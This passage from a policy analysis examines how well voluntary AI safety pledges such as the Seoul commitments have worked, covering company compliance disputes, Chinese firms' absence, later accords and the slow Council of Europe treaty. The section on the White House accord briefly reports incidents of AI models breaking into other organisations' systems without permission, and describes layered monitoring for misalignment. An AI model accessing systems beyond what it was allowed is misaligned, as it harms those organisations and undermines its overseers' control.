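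Firms scored lowest on protecting model weights against theft, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only the lower figure can be right. No firm met more than two of the three indicators, so the other five firms could have earned at most 10 of the 48 possible points, or 21 percent.

As with the Seoul record, it is hard to tell from the study whether the pledges changed what the firms did. Wang and colleagues don't know how the firms would have scored in June 2023, before anyone signed. They suspect that the first seven signatories did better because their business practices already matched the commitments. Those seven included the firms that were furthest along in safety work when the White House approached them.

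The study is also limited as evidence that pledges can reach firms in other countries. Fourteen of the sixteen companies are American, and their own government asked for the promises. It could question their executives in Congress, buy their products or threaten them with regulation. If a pledge to a firm's own government left this many gaps, a pledge to a foreign government would probably leave more, unless it were better written. The Seoul text is better written in at least one respect, since outsiders can check whether a framework exists.

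### Google and the British parliamentarians

Deciding whether a firm with a framework has breached its pledge is harder than counting missing documents, as the dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates.

Google opened an experimental version of the model to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, a short document about a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. In August, more than 60 British parliamentarians signed the letter that PauseAI UK had organised, in which they accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They complained that people had been using one of the world's most capable models for weeks before anyone outside Google could read how the company had tested it. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it, and to disclose which outside bodies had tested it and when.

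A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson said its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and others. Earlier in the year, Google had defended not publishing a model card for the March version by calling that version experimental.

Google had a defensible case on the wording of the pledge. The signatories promised to assess a model before deploying it, and Google said it had done so. They also promised to be transparent about how they carry out the commitments, but they set no date for reporting on any particular model. The parliamentarians had a stronger case on the pledge's purpose, because a safety report that comes out three weeks after release cannot help anyone decide whether the release was wise.

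No one was responsible for settling the dispute. The letter came from British legislators, but the British government is not Google's home government under the Seoul text, even though the laboratory that built the model is in London. The legislators could embarrass Google, and they did get a reply. Parliament could have gone further only by passing a law.

### xAI's late framework

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a clearer obligation and missed it more plainly. At the February 2025 deadline it had no finished framework. It produced a draft, in a file dated 20 February, and said that a revised version would follow within three months. The three months ran out in May with no new version. In July xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at that point, without a safety report. The final framework, together with a model card for Grok 4, appeared in August.

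When researchers at rival companies criticised the Grok 4 release, Dan Hendrycks, an xAI adviser who had welcomed the Seoul text as a foundation for law, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI had not published the results, so it was failing to keep its commitment to openness, and the public had to rely on Hendrycks's word that xAI had kept its commitment to assess the model.

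The delay was bad, but the wording may matter more in the long run. According to METR, the February draft outlined thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage safety, and the final version contained ones that xAI "may utilize". It is hard to show that a firm has broken a promise that covers only what it may do. Even so, in November 2025 the Future of Life Institute put xAI in its best category, published and substantially implemented, based on the company's own survey answer. Eight months later, the institute gave xAI's framework a D.

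No government punished xAI for any of this, and the only pressure came from campaigners, journalists and researchers at rival firms. The American government, as xAI's home government, could have asked for an explanation. Britain and South Korea, which had announced xAI's signature, could have asked too, but xAI didn't owe them an answer.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's framework was the oldest, and The Midas Project had graded it the best. In February 2026 the company published version 3.0, which dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. The newsletter Transformer reported that month, in *The end of voluntary pauses*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if, for example, it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

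Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic gave collective action problems as its reason. This is the competition argument applied to a single firm. If Anthropic stops and its rivals keep going, one of them, perhaps a less careful company, still builds the dangerous model, and Anthropic loses its influence over how the industry develops.

METR's policy director saw the change as a further sign that the world is not ready for AI's worst dangers. He also worried that without clear yes-or-no thresholds, the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment when anyone would feel obliged to stop.

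The Seoul promise to stop made no exception for a firm whose competitors carry on, so a company that went ahead for that reason, with risks above its own threshold, would break the promise. But the firms also reserved the right to change their approaches if they explained why, and Anthropic explained its change. Whether that is enough depends on how one reads the clause, and the signatories named nobody to settle the question. As far as anyone knows, Anthropic has not yet had to rely on the change, so the conflict is only between its policy and the Seoul text. Releasing a dangerous model that it ought to have withheld would be much more serious.

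To its credit, Anthropic announced the change openly, which is more useful to outsiders than a promise left on a company's website after the company has abandoned it. The Future of Life Institute still gave Anthropic's framework a B- in July 2026, the best grade of the nine firms, so none of the others had overtaken it by being stricter.

The reason Anthropic gave weakens the reach argument more than the change itself does. If leading developers in many countries have all pledged to stop at a dangerous threshold, each should be able to stop without fearing that the rest will continue. Twenty-one months after Seoul, Anthropic, the signatory with the most developed framework, did not trust the others to stop. Google warned in the framework it published shortly before the Paris summit that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI, in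 the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These three firms' frameworks were the models for the Seoul text, and all three firms had made, or were keeping open, an exception that depended on what their rivals did.

Anyone checking Anthropic's conduct also has to know which version of the document was in force on the day a model came out. The company has revised it four times since version 3.0, according to METR's list.

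### A model that Britain did not get to test

The AI Security Institute's work with American firms depends on their consent. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Through them, British officials learn what the models can do, and the companies get experts who attack their safeguards to find weaknesses.

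In 2024 three of four developers had yet to give the access they had agreed to, but the arrangement later worked fairly well. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development. In April 2026 AISI published tests of a preview of Mythos, Anthropic's model with the strongest hacking abilities. The preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

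On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners without first giving it to AISI. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as saying that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access. British officials feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist in line with the Trump administration. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), people in Britain feared that frontier models would end up being reviewed only in Washington.

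Anthropic gave no public reason and did not answer ITPro's request for comment. The Cabinet Office avoided criticising the company. A spokesperson said AISI was still working closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the episode a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation in London, expected similar episodes because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called a British strategy that counts on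 AISI's access beyond the next two years "unserious".

Withholding one model may have been an isolated decision, and Anthropic could have had an ordinary reason for it, such as a tight schedule. Still, the episode made it clearer that Britain's cooperative approach had worked for as long as the companies were willing to take part. Anthropic almost certainly did not breach the Seoul commitments, because the firms promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and AISI is not a body of Anthropic's home government. The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*, a Reuters report from late September, noted concerns that Britain's light-touch, cooperative approach might be insufficient.

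A law might not have secured quick access to the model either. The EU has binding rules for AI developers, but its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 only that same month, after months of talks, and did not have Mythos 5.1. This is a weak test of the AI Act because a different office enforces it, but it suggests that having a law does not guarantee access to a model.

### What is left for a government that is not the home government

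At Seoul, the signatories gave home governments a special role. This raises the practical question of what role remains for a government that hosts only a firm's customers or one of its laboratories.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a firm could tell its home government before it starts training a model, including the dates of the training run, the computing power, a description of the data, the abilities the firm expects, where the computers are and who will test the result. He argues that this would take little effort, because a company about to spend heavily on training already has all of it on file. Officials could also check the items against each other, since computing power, training time and the amount of data together give a rough forecast of how capable a model will be. If a company reported enormous computing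 power but modest expected abilities, an official would have a reason to ask questions.

Officials in another country could do the same calculations, but the firms did not promise to give them the numbers. In the frameworks that Zhang and colleagues examined, Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" about models that needed stronger security. Google DeepMind said it would inform "appropriate government authorities" when a model reached one of its critical levels. Those authorities could include the British government if Google thinks it appropriate.

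Even home governments have received less information than the Seoul text might suggest. Wang and colleagues found that, of the sixteen White House signatories, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show by the end of 2024 that they shared non-public information with the American government. Since then, the government has also kept some of its own work from the public. Semafor reported in September 2026 that the Trump administration had declined to publish its security framework for AI, and that organisations on the left and the right had asked for its release. So a foreign government can't assume that the home government is holding firms to their pledges.

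A firm's home government also has powers that don't depend on the Seoul pledges. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026), the US government ordered the company three days later to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for every customer. The government lifted the restriction on Fable 5 in July.

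The order shows how a government with real authority over a firm can hold it to account, though the purpose here was national security and Anthropic had broken no pledge. Britain could not have issued such an order for American customers. British users lost the models overnight because of this one, and their government had no say.

Without a law of its own, a host government can still question a firm and publicise its failure to reply. It can make its testers good enough that firms want to work with them, which has been Britain's main strategy. It can also choose which companies' products its ministries and hospitals buy. Britain has another option because it keeps the official list of signatories, and firms valued a place on that list in 2024. Officials could add a note beside the eight firms that METR found had published no framework, or remove them. They have not updated the page since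 the frameworks fell due.

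## Which AI firms the pledges have not reached

Most of China's leading AI developers are missing from the official list of firms that signed the Seoul commitments, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot and Xiaomi, which all train large language models. The big American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) all signed. Ministers measured the pledge's reach by the spread of countries on the list. Counting the missing firms makes its reach look smaller, but it suits an argument that is largely about China.

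### How close the missing firms are to the frontier

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, is the best known of the six. After it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, Nvidia had the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock-market history. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a brief on Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), calls these models "unavoidable" in the global competition. Alibaba, the online retailer, began developing its Qwen models well before R1. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent, which owns WeChat, can each offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people. Moonshot, a start-up, and Xiaomi, better known for phones, both release open-weight models that compete with DeepSeek's.

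Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reported in June that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department, and that the latest model from Zhipu, which did sign at Seoul, had closed the gap with the top American ones. American firms have since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, so it may be safer to say the gap has narrowed. The best Chinese models are probably still somewhat behind the best American ones, and the size of the gap changes every few months.

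A firm whose models trail the leaders by a year can still be dangerous, because its models will reach a given danger threshold about a year after the leaders' models do, and nobody can take the weights back once they are public. But on a strict reading, the Seoul thresholds don't cover firms that trail the leaders, so Britain might not have gained much even if DeepSeek had signed.

Timing explains part of the gap. DeepSeek was not an obvious firm to invite in May 2024, and *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) described it as "previously little-known" the following January. Officials who compile a list by invitation can only include firms they have heard of. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem because it applies to a new developer that releases a model in Europe, even if officials did not know of the firm. Officials can add firms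 to a list later, but DeepSeek was not one of the two Chinese firms that Britain added ten days after Singer's article.

### Signatories that have left the race

Some of the firms on the list no longer compete at the frontier. Inflection AI lost most of its staff, including two of its three founders, to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit, and turned to selling AI to businesses. The Chinese firm 01.AI stopped training the largest models in early 2025, at about the time Britain added it to the list. It moved to building business products on other developers' models, including those of DeepSeek, which has not joined the list.

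Some signatories may never have been at the frontier. Samsung, Cohere, Mistral AI, Naver, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute probably have no model that qualifies under a strict reading of the Seoul definition. Some of them may catch up, but the fact that signatories are based in six countries is weak evidence of where the most dangerous models are likely to come from. Of the nine signatories based outside the United States, Zhipu has the best claim to be near the frontier.

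These gaps weaken what was probably the best argument for the reach of pledges, that they cover even the most careless firm. A pledge can raise the lowest score only if that firm signs it. In the earlier example of ten invented firms, three are outside the law and each gains 0.2 by signing. If only one of those three signs, the pledge adds 0.2 to the total instead of 0.6, and the lowest score stays at 0.

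### China's own safety commitments

At least four of the six missing firms have made a safety pledge in China. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, organised by the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry body. Zhang and colleagues name Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance among the signatories, and AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*, a short summary of the text, adds Huawei and Tencent. Neither source names Moonshot or Xiaomi.

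The table sets the Chinese promises, as AGORA summarises them and Zhang and colleagues quote them, beside those made at Seoul.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Before public release and throughout a model's life, including red-teaming and alignment checks |
| Fixing problems | Describe how the firm will find and apply mitigations | Set up ways to manage security flaws and other risks, and fix them in good time |
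| Responsibility inside the firm | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Set up safety and risk-management teams |
| Security | Guard unreleased model weights against theft | Protect data and infrastructure |
| Openness | Publish a safety framework and report on progress | Increase transparency |
| Building capacity | Keep investing in the ability to manage risks | Do safety research |
| Intolerable risk | Set thresholds and explain them | No counterpart reported |
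| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model if no mitigation is enough | No counterpart reported |

The Chinese wording on testing is, if anything, firmer, since the firms promised to "perform continuous testing throughout the model's lifecycle" and not only where appropriate. Singer argued that the two groups of companies were converging, which seems right for testing, staffing and security. METR lists his article as being about how the Chinese commitments mirror the Seoul text.

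This is much less true of thresholds and stopping, the most distinctive parts of the Seoul text. Zhang and colleagues say that this kind of planning, where a firm states in advance what it will do if a model becomes dangerous, is underdeveloped in China.

Chinese firms have since moved a little closer. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association convened a session that updated the commitments, and five more companies signed. In the new version, signatories promise to do more to assess how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

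The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with thresholds. When a model approaches a "yellow line", the developer should add safeguards and oversight before continuing. Crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on further development or release. One red line concerns models that make it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents, and the framework lists the tests a developer should run for it. Developers should also predict a model's abilities before training it. The framework is closer to the Seoul idea than the seventeen firms' text is, and in places more specific. But the laboratory and Concordia wrote it as an example for companies to adopt, so it does not commit DeepSeek or Alibaba to anything.

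### Whether two pledges can do the work of one

A Chinese pledge may well do more to change what Chinese firms do than a British and South Korean one. The state that licenses the firms' services backs the alliance, which can follow up in a way that a foreign ministry cannot. Official scrutiny in China also doesn't depend on who signed at Seoul. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute with government ties, evaluated fifteen code-generation models from Zhipu, which had signed at Seoul, and from its non-signatory rivals DeepSeek and Alibaba (the Qwen family). It judged two of the models high risk. It was concerned, among other things, about how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code.

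Foreign governments get less from a Chinese firm's pledge. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyber-attacks but has not published the results. If DeepSeek had signed at Seoul, it would have promised to report publicly on how it manages such risks. That might not have changed much, since by METR's count none of the three Chinese signatories has published its framework, but it would at least have given outsiders a promise to cite.

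The bigger difference is in what rivals can expect of each other. An American firm deciding whether to hold back a dangerous model would want to know whether DeepSeek would do the same, and this kind of worry led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause. DeepSeek has promised to test, but testing is much easier than stopping, and a firm can test a model thoroughly and still release it.

Two national pledges could probably replace a shared text for ordinary safety work, because each firm gains something from testing its own models whatever its rivals do. It hardly matters whether the promise is in Chinese or English, or who collected it. A promise to stop, however, is worth much more when the other side has made it too. Only a text with both American and Chinese signatories can provide that assurance, and even the Seoul text provides it weakly, because each firm sets its own threshold for stopping.

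Singer saw the Paris summit in February 2025 as a chance for American and Chinese companies to agree on safety and security measures, but DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not signed the Seoul pledges when the summit opened.

For the invented firms, a Chinese pledge could recover some of the gain lost when firms don't sign the Seoul text. If it also raised each absent firm's score by 0.2, the total would return to what it was when all three had signed. But that gain would come from a Chinese industry body and would not give Britain or the United States a reason to rely on pledges.

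### Who joined the other pledges

At least four sets of principles or promises for AI developers, besides the Chinese one, have appeared since late 2023. The table compares them by the firms that took part.

| Text | Date | Firms, by headquarters | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code | 30 October 2023 | No list of signatories | Eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct |
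| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024, extended February 2025 | 11 American, 3 Chinese, 2 South Korean, 2 Emirati, 1 Canadian, 1 French | Safety frameworks, thresholds, a promise to stop |
| Chinese AI Safety Commitments | December 2024, updated July 2025 | 17 Chinese, then 5 more | Testing, safety teams, security, transparency |
| New Delhi commitments | 19 February 2026 | 6 American, 4 Indian and 1 Canadian named | Data on how people use AI, tests in more languages |
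| White House Joint Commitment | 29 September 2026 | 6 American | Internal controls, outside auditors, board oversight |
| Dumfries House Principles | 4 December 2026 | 6 American firms named as participants | Ten principles for human-centred AI |

The Hiroshima code is the oldest of these, predating Seoul by almost seven months. Hogan Lovells (2023), a law firm, describes it as a voluntary code for AI developers from the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. Firms take part by following it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a reporting scheme in which developers publicly describe how they apply the code. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so a Chinese developer that reported would be answering to a group that its own government does not belong to.

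#### New Delhi

In February 2026 India hosted the fourth of the summits that began at Bletchley, and its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced commitments from AI firms. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, lists eleven participants, though there may have been others: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

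These firms promised to develop better measures of how AI spreads through the economy and to publish anonymised data on its use by the next summit. They also promised to evaluate models better in different languages and cultural settings. India has good reason to want that because it has so many languages, and Sarvam launched a model at the summit that handles 22 of them. None of these promises concerns biological weapons, loss of control or when to stop. The Asia Group expects firms to report their progress through channels such as the OECD's Hiroshima scheme.

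All seven firms from outside India that made pledges at New Delhi had already signed at Seoul. The four Indian developers were new, so the New Delhi pledges increased the number of firms making international promises, but only on a different subject from the Seoul pledges.

#### The White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House also calls its Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. All six are American and had already signed the Seoul commitments.

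The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* sets out four layers of control:

1. The firm monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and signs of misalignment, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

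The promise about hacking followed incidents at three of the signatories, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* explains. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

The six companies' pledge is stronger on accountability than the Seoul commitments, under which a firm need only explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", because the six promised to bring in an outside auditor. But the pledge's four layers include no thresholds and no promise to stop.

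In December the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines. LaCasse describes them as binding, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes softer language from the White House. By 31 December 2026 the firms are to form internal teams, hire an auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. They have committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and by the same date they "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance. SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, appears on the December list in place of xAI.

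As with the White House's 2023 commitments, the need to reach firms in many countries cannot explain the choice of a pledge. The companies wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, which fits the idea of a pledge as a draft for legislation. Trump's statement to reporters that the companies should police themselves fits that idea less well.

#### Dumfries House

The British text of December 2026 began in September, when King Charles invited technology leaders to Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, then developed the principles in confidential talks. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among those that took part. The table counts Google DeepMind as part of Google.

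It isn't clear that the firms signed anything. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls them signatories, but the Ditchley Foundation refers only to people who "contributed to the development of the Principles". The difference matters if someone later accuses a firm of breaking its word.

The ten principles cover safety, honesty, human accountability, the environment, work and education. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises one as saying that caution at the frontier is common sense. The National quotes a more concrete line, that "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A court could use such a rule if it were law, but the principle doesn't specify what share is proportionate or who decides.

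Ditchley says that it did not set out to prescribe a regulatory system. AsiaOne's *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praising an initiative that "looks beyond regulation". John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, also welcomed the principles but said that engineers still had to turn them into practice, including by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

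### Why Chinese firms are missing

No later pledge has drawn the same mix of firms as the Seoul pledge. No Chinese company appears among the named participants at New Delhi, the White House or Dumfries House. Naver, Samsung, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Mistral are also absent, although G42 was part of a supercomputer deal announced around the New Delhi summit. Apart from four Indian developers, every firm named in the three 2026 texts was already on the Seoul list.

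Chinese companies seem to be missing from different pledges for different reasons. The White House accord left them out because an American president was asking American companies to reassure the American public. At Seoul, several Chinese companies were invited and declined, if the Carnegie Endowment's account is right. It isn't known why, or whether Beijing had a say. By the end of that year many of China's main developers had a pledge of their own, which may have made a foreign one seem unnecessary, but that can't explain why companies declined in May.

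It is unclear whether any Chinese company attended the September meeting at Dumfries House. NDTV Profit's *King Charles III Urges Global AI Leaders To Establish Urgent Ethical Safeguards* (2026) reports that Buckingham Palace confirmed China was represented but gave no details. The representative may have been an official, an academic, or someone from a company that preferred not to be named in December. Ditchley already knew whom to ask, because it had run a discussion with Chinese participants before the Bletchley summit in 2023.

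At New Delhi the Chinese government was more willing to take part than Chinese firms apparently were. China joined the United States, the EU and others in endorsing the summit's declaration, which had 89 backers. At Seoul, Zhipu had signed while Beijing stayed out. The New Delhi commitments contained little that a Chinese developer would find threatening, so their content doesn't explain why none is named. Politics may have played a part, as India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains, the day after the firms' announcement. That is a guess, and the organisers may not have asked any Chinese firms.

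At Seoul, a Chinese firm made a promise that its government would not make, but this has not become common. No Chinese firm is known to have joined an international pledge on AI safety since the additions of February 2025, and Chinese models have become much more important in that time. Defenders of pledges can fairly say that what happened at Seoul could happen again.

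## Whether governments could have made a treaty instead

In principle, a treaty has more reach than the Seoul commitments because it could cover Chinese developers that have never signed a foreign pledge. If Beijing joined one and wrote it into Chinese law, DeepSeek and Alibaba would have to comply along with Zhipu. Defenders of pledges reply that a treaty would have taken years, if it was possible at all, while the firms made their promises within months.

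Governments probably could not have made a treaty in 2024. There is less support for the claim that they had tried and failed, because neither statement they agreed at Seoul proposed a treaty on severe AI risks.

### How a treaty reaches a firm

Suppose governments wanted a treaty under which no firm could release a model above an agreed level of danger. It would reach a firm in five steps:

1. Diplomats negotiate a text.
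2. Governments sign it. A signature shows that a government supports the text, but usually the state is not yet bound.
3. States ratify the treaty, meaning that they formally agree to be bound. It takes effect once enough of them have done so, and only for those states.
4. Each of these states passes a law, if it lacks one, that makes its firms do what the treaty requires.
5. A regulator in each state enforces that law.

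A state can drop out at any step, and nothing changes for a firm until the fourth. At the end, Zhipu would have to obey a Chinese law, and Chinese officials would check that it did. Britain still couldn't inspect Zhipu's offices, but it could complain to Beijing if Chinese officials let the firm ignore the law, whereas under the Seoul commitments it can only complain to Zhipu.

### The one binding AI treaty

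Governments have made one binding treaty on AI, and it is the best guide to how long another would take. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, drew it up with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The advocacy group CAIDP, which followed the drafting, dates the first outline to December 2021. The treaty was adopted on 17 May 2024, according to Newsbeast's Greek news report *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*, four days before Britain and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments.

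| Step | Date | Months since the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Expert committee publishes an outline | December 2021 | 0 |
| Ministers adopt the text | 17 May 2024 | 29 |
| Governments begin to sign | 5 September 2024 | 33 |
| The EU ratifies | 15 May 2026 | 53 |
| The treaty takes effect | Not by late October 2026 | More than 58 |

By late October 2026 the EU was still the only one of 21 signatories to have ratified the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect a little over three months after it gets them. At least four more signatories must therefore ratify, including three member states, since the EU isn't one. If four had done so on 15 December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027, more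 than five years after the outline.

If governments had started work on a treaty about severe risks at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and kept to the same pace, they would have adopted a text in April 2026 and begun signing it that August. The first ratification would have come in spring 2028. The American administration that attended Bletchley left office in January 2025, fifteen months before the text would have been adopted.

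Governments can sometimes make treaties quickly. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and it took effect that October. But they had already been discussing a test ban for years, only three governments had to agree, and each could detect most of the others' explosions from a distance.

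An AI treaty might also need only a few governments. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, that frontier AI comes from the United States, "a little bit" from China and basically nowhere else. Detecting violations would be much harder, because nobody can reliably tell from abroad whether a firm has trained a model past a danger threshold.

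### What the convention asks of firms

The Council of Europe's AI convention is binding, but it would do little about the risks that firms promised to manage at Seoul. It is mainly about human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). States must apply it to AI that public authorities use. For private firms' AI, they only have to "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's rules to the firms or by taking "other appropriate measures", and they must declare which they have chosen.

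Norway and the EU chose to apply the rules, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply them through its AI Act, which already binds Mistral and every other provider in the European market, so ratification adds few if any duties for these firms.

The convention has wide exemptions. It doesn't cover national defence, and states needn't apply it to work that protects their national security. It also leaves out research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. The AI Act has roughly the same gap before release, though a lawyer might argue that the convention would apply to a test in which AI agents break into a hospital's network, because such a test could cause that kind of interference.

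States should require testing, "where appropriate", before a system's first use. Similar wording weakened the Seoul commitments. States must also consider whether some uses of AI need a ban. But there are no thresholds for dangerous abilities, and no firm has to stop developing anything. Each state chooses its own body to oversee compliance, reports to the other parties within two years and can leave at about three months' notice.

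So a binding text can be shallower than a pledge, at least on paper. Zhipu promised more about stopping at Seoul than any government would by ratifying this convention, as one would expect from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument, given how many governments could accept the treaty. Critics of pledges shouldn't assume that a treaty on severe risks, had governments agreed one in 2024, would have required much of firms.

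### Who can join it

The United States signed the treaty on the first day and Canada in February 2025, and France is covered as a member of the EU. Thirteen of the twenty Seoul signatories are based in these three countries. So far only the EU has agreed to be bound, and Mistral is the only one of the thirteen based there. The other seven firms are based in China, South Korea and the UAE, which have not signed.

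Governments could not easily have made a treaty instead. A note by the Council of Europe (2025) explains that states which neither belong to the organisation nor helped to write its AI convention can join only after it takes effect, and only if all the existing parties agree to invite them. Any one party could therefore keep China out, and South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, would also have to wait for an invitation. This procedure is stricter than the one described in Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark*, which reported that any country would be able to join later if it committed to comply.

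The only binding AI treaty available in 2024 excluded the Chinese and Emirati governments, but firms from both countries joined a pledge within months. This supports the case for pledges.

Britain's conduct is harder to defend. It also signed on the first day, but it had not ratified by late October 2026. Britain used pledges because treaties are slow, yet it could have helped to speed this one up, since its ratification would count towards the three that the convention needs from member states. It may have delayed because ratifying would mean deciding what to do about private firms, which the government was struggling to agree on for its own AI bill.

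### The refusals in Paris, New Delhi and Shenzhen

At the Paris summit in February 2025, 61 countries, including China, France, India and Canada, signed a non-binding statement of shared priorities on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, Computer Weekly reported. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said only that the government would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in UK national interests". Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, couldn't tell whether Britain objected to any part of the text or wanted to stay on good terms with Donald Trump and American investors.

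In Paris, Britain refused to sign a summit statement that the Chinese government was willing to sign. Nine months earlier, a previous British government had promoted a pledge partly because a Chinese firm had signed it. But Britain didn't give up much on safety by refusing. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said the statement failed to build on the safety commitments of previous summits.

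American opposition hardened over the next two years. In Paris, vice-president JD Vance still wanted "international regulatory regimes", as long as they helped AI to grow. At the New Delhi summit a year later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." On 19 November 2026, Trump told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

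The United States endorsed the summit declaration in New Delhi. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, notes that the declaration refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. It suggests that Washington may accept cooperation of that kind even as it rejects binding rules and new international bodies.

China, unlike the United States, has publicly moved toward global governance of AI. The Express Tribune's *Xi pushes for global AI watchdog at APEC* (2025) reported that President Xi Jinping had proposed a global body to govern AI, which Firstpost's *At APEC summit, Xi calls for global AI regulator* names as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Beijing risks little by supporting such a body while Washington is certain to refuse, and that support is far from accepting limits on DeepSeek. Still, if a treaty is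 impossible today, the main obstacle is the United States, which could also bind its own firms by law without one.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

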